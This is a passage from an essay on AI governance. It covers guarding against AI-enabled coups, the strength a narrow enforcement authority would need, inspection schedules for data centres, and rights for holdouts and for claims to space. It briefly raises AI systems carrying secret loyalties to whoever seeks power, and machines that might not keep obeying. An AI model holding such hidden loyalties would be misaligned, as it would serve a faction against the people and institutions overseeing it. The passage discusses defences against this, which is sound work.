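Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend in *AI-Enabled Coups* that developers train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, let independent teams check them for secret loyalties, and give several outside groups access to the most capable models. With these measures, a plot would need more people. A rule against helping with coups would offer little protection if a chief executive could order a few engineers to remove it quickly. Any change to the rules should therefore need approval from people the chief executive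 cannot dismiss, and should leave a permanent record.

In government, the same principle would mean buying military AI from several suppliers and giving courts and legislatures their own experts and capable AI. Legislators would also need to know which systems the army uses and whose orders those systems follow.

Amodei's embedded evaluators could notice a secret project inside a company. They would offer less protection against a government that hired or licensed them, unless they also reported to courts or opposition parties. The power to block risky training has a similar weakness. A president could use it to stop every company except a loyal one, so courts would need to be able to review each decision quickly.

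These checks slow decisions and give more people access to secrets that a foreign rival would like to steal. The drawbacks seem worth accepting while rivals are close in ability, because a plot needs to succeed only once. Persuading a government to accept them during a war would be much harder.

### Could a narrow authority avoid both dangers?

A singleton could stop selection, but anyone who captured it would control the world. Spreading power widely would prevent anyone from gaining that control in a single capture, but selection would continue. An authority that enforced only a few rules might be a compromise. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that would guarantee security and do very little else, so people would hardly notice it in daily life.

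Limiting the authority's duties does not by itself limit its strength. It must be strong enough to defeat any one party that breaks the rules, but too weak to defeat all the parties together. Suppose the authority faces ten equally strong parties, whose combined military strength is the sum of their individual strengths. It can defeat any one of them if it has more than about 9 per cent of the total strength, including its own, and the ten together can defeat it if it has less than half.

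| Number of equally strong parties | Safe share for the authority if attack and defence are equally easy | Safe share if an attacker needs three times the defender's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 9–50% | 23–75% |
| Two | 33–50% | 60–75% |
| One | None | None |

The range of power the authority can safely hold is widest when power is already widely spread, and no amount is safe if one party has all the strength outside the authority. Spreading power and creating a narrow authority are therefore complementary, as long as people spread power first. Strong defences protect everyone from conquest, but they also protect rule-breakers from the authority.

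The ten parties are safe only if they act together. An authority that can defeat any one of them could defeat them all in turn while the rest looked on, much as Cortés used the Aztecs' enemies as allies before Spain came to rule those allies too. The authority would also have to grow with the economy. An economy that grows by 10 per cent a year is about 117 times larger after fifty years, so an authority that stayed the same size would soon be powerless. To grow, it would need taxes and new weapons, and each increase in its power would give someone a chance to capture it.

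A narrow authority could reduce both dangers without removing either. Selection would continue wherever the authority's rules did not apply. Stopping it completely would require controlling how fast everyone grows and how many copies they make of themselves, and an authority with those powers would no longer be narrow. A more modest aim is to protect people who fall behind.

#### Checking that everyone obeys

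The authority would need to find violations before they gave anyone a decisive lead. Random inspection can do this for large, registered data centres. If inspectors visited a random fifth of them each month, a violation at one centre would have a 7 per cent chance of going undetected for a year, but a 51 per cent chance of going undetected for three months. AI that doubled in capability every month would be eight times as capable after those three months. Inspectors would also miss any centre they did not know about. If Buterin is right about laptops, they would eventually have to search homes, which would require the sort of surveillance a tyrant would want.

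Inspection is therefore most useful early, while dangerous AI still requires large buildings and a lot of electricity. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would also give inspectors more time to find a violation.

#### Protecting holdouts

A powerful state can protect holdouts, but that protection can be unreliable. India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island in the Andamans, whose inhabitants refuse contact. Yet in 2022 it approved a port, an airport and a new town on Great Nicobar, in the same territory, where the Shompen people live largely apart from outsiders. North Sentinel has little that anyone else wants, but Great Nicobar lies near one of the world's busiest shipping routes.

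Holdouts would need rights that remain in force when their land becomes valuable. An agreement could require their consent for any change and give several strong parties a duty to defend them. It should also guarantee them a fixed amount of land and energy. A guarantee of fair market access would be much weaker, because faster-growing neighbours could outbid them. Reserving land for holdouts would keep it from neighbours who wanted it, some of whom might have very good uses for it.

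#### Limits on claims to space

The authority would also need to decide who may claim the rest of the solar system and other stars. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory. It is less clear about mining, and in 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own the resources they extract in space. A company could perhaps mine and own everything in an asteroid without claiming the asteroid itself.

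One possible rule would reserve a tenth of every newly settled system for people who do not expand. Fast growers could compete for the rest, and selection among them would continue. But people who do not expand would always have at least a tenth of the newly settled resources, whereas under unlimited competition their share would approach zero.

Enforcing such a rule would be easiest before anyone left. If a self-copying probe departed at half the speed of light and a pursuer followed ten years later at 60 per cent of light speed, the pursuer would need fifty years to catch it. A pursuer no faster than the probe would never catch it. The authority would therefore have to inspect probes before launch, or send its own machines with them to enforce the rule on arrival. Those machines would have to keep following the authority's instructions for centuries without help from Earth, and nobody knows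 how to guarantee that.
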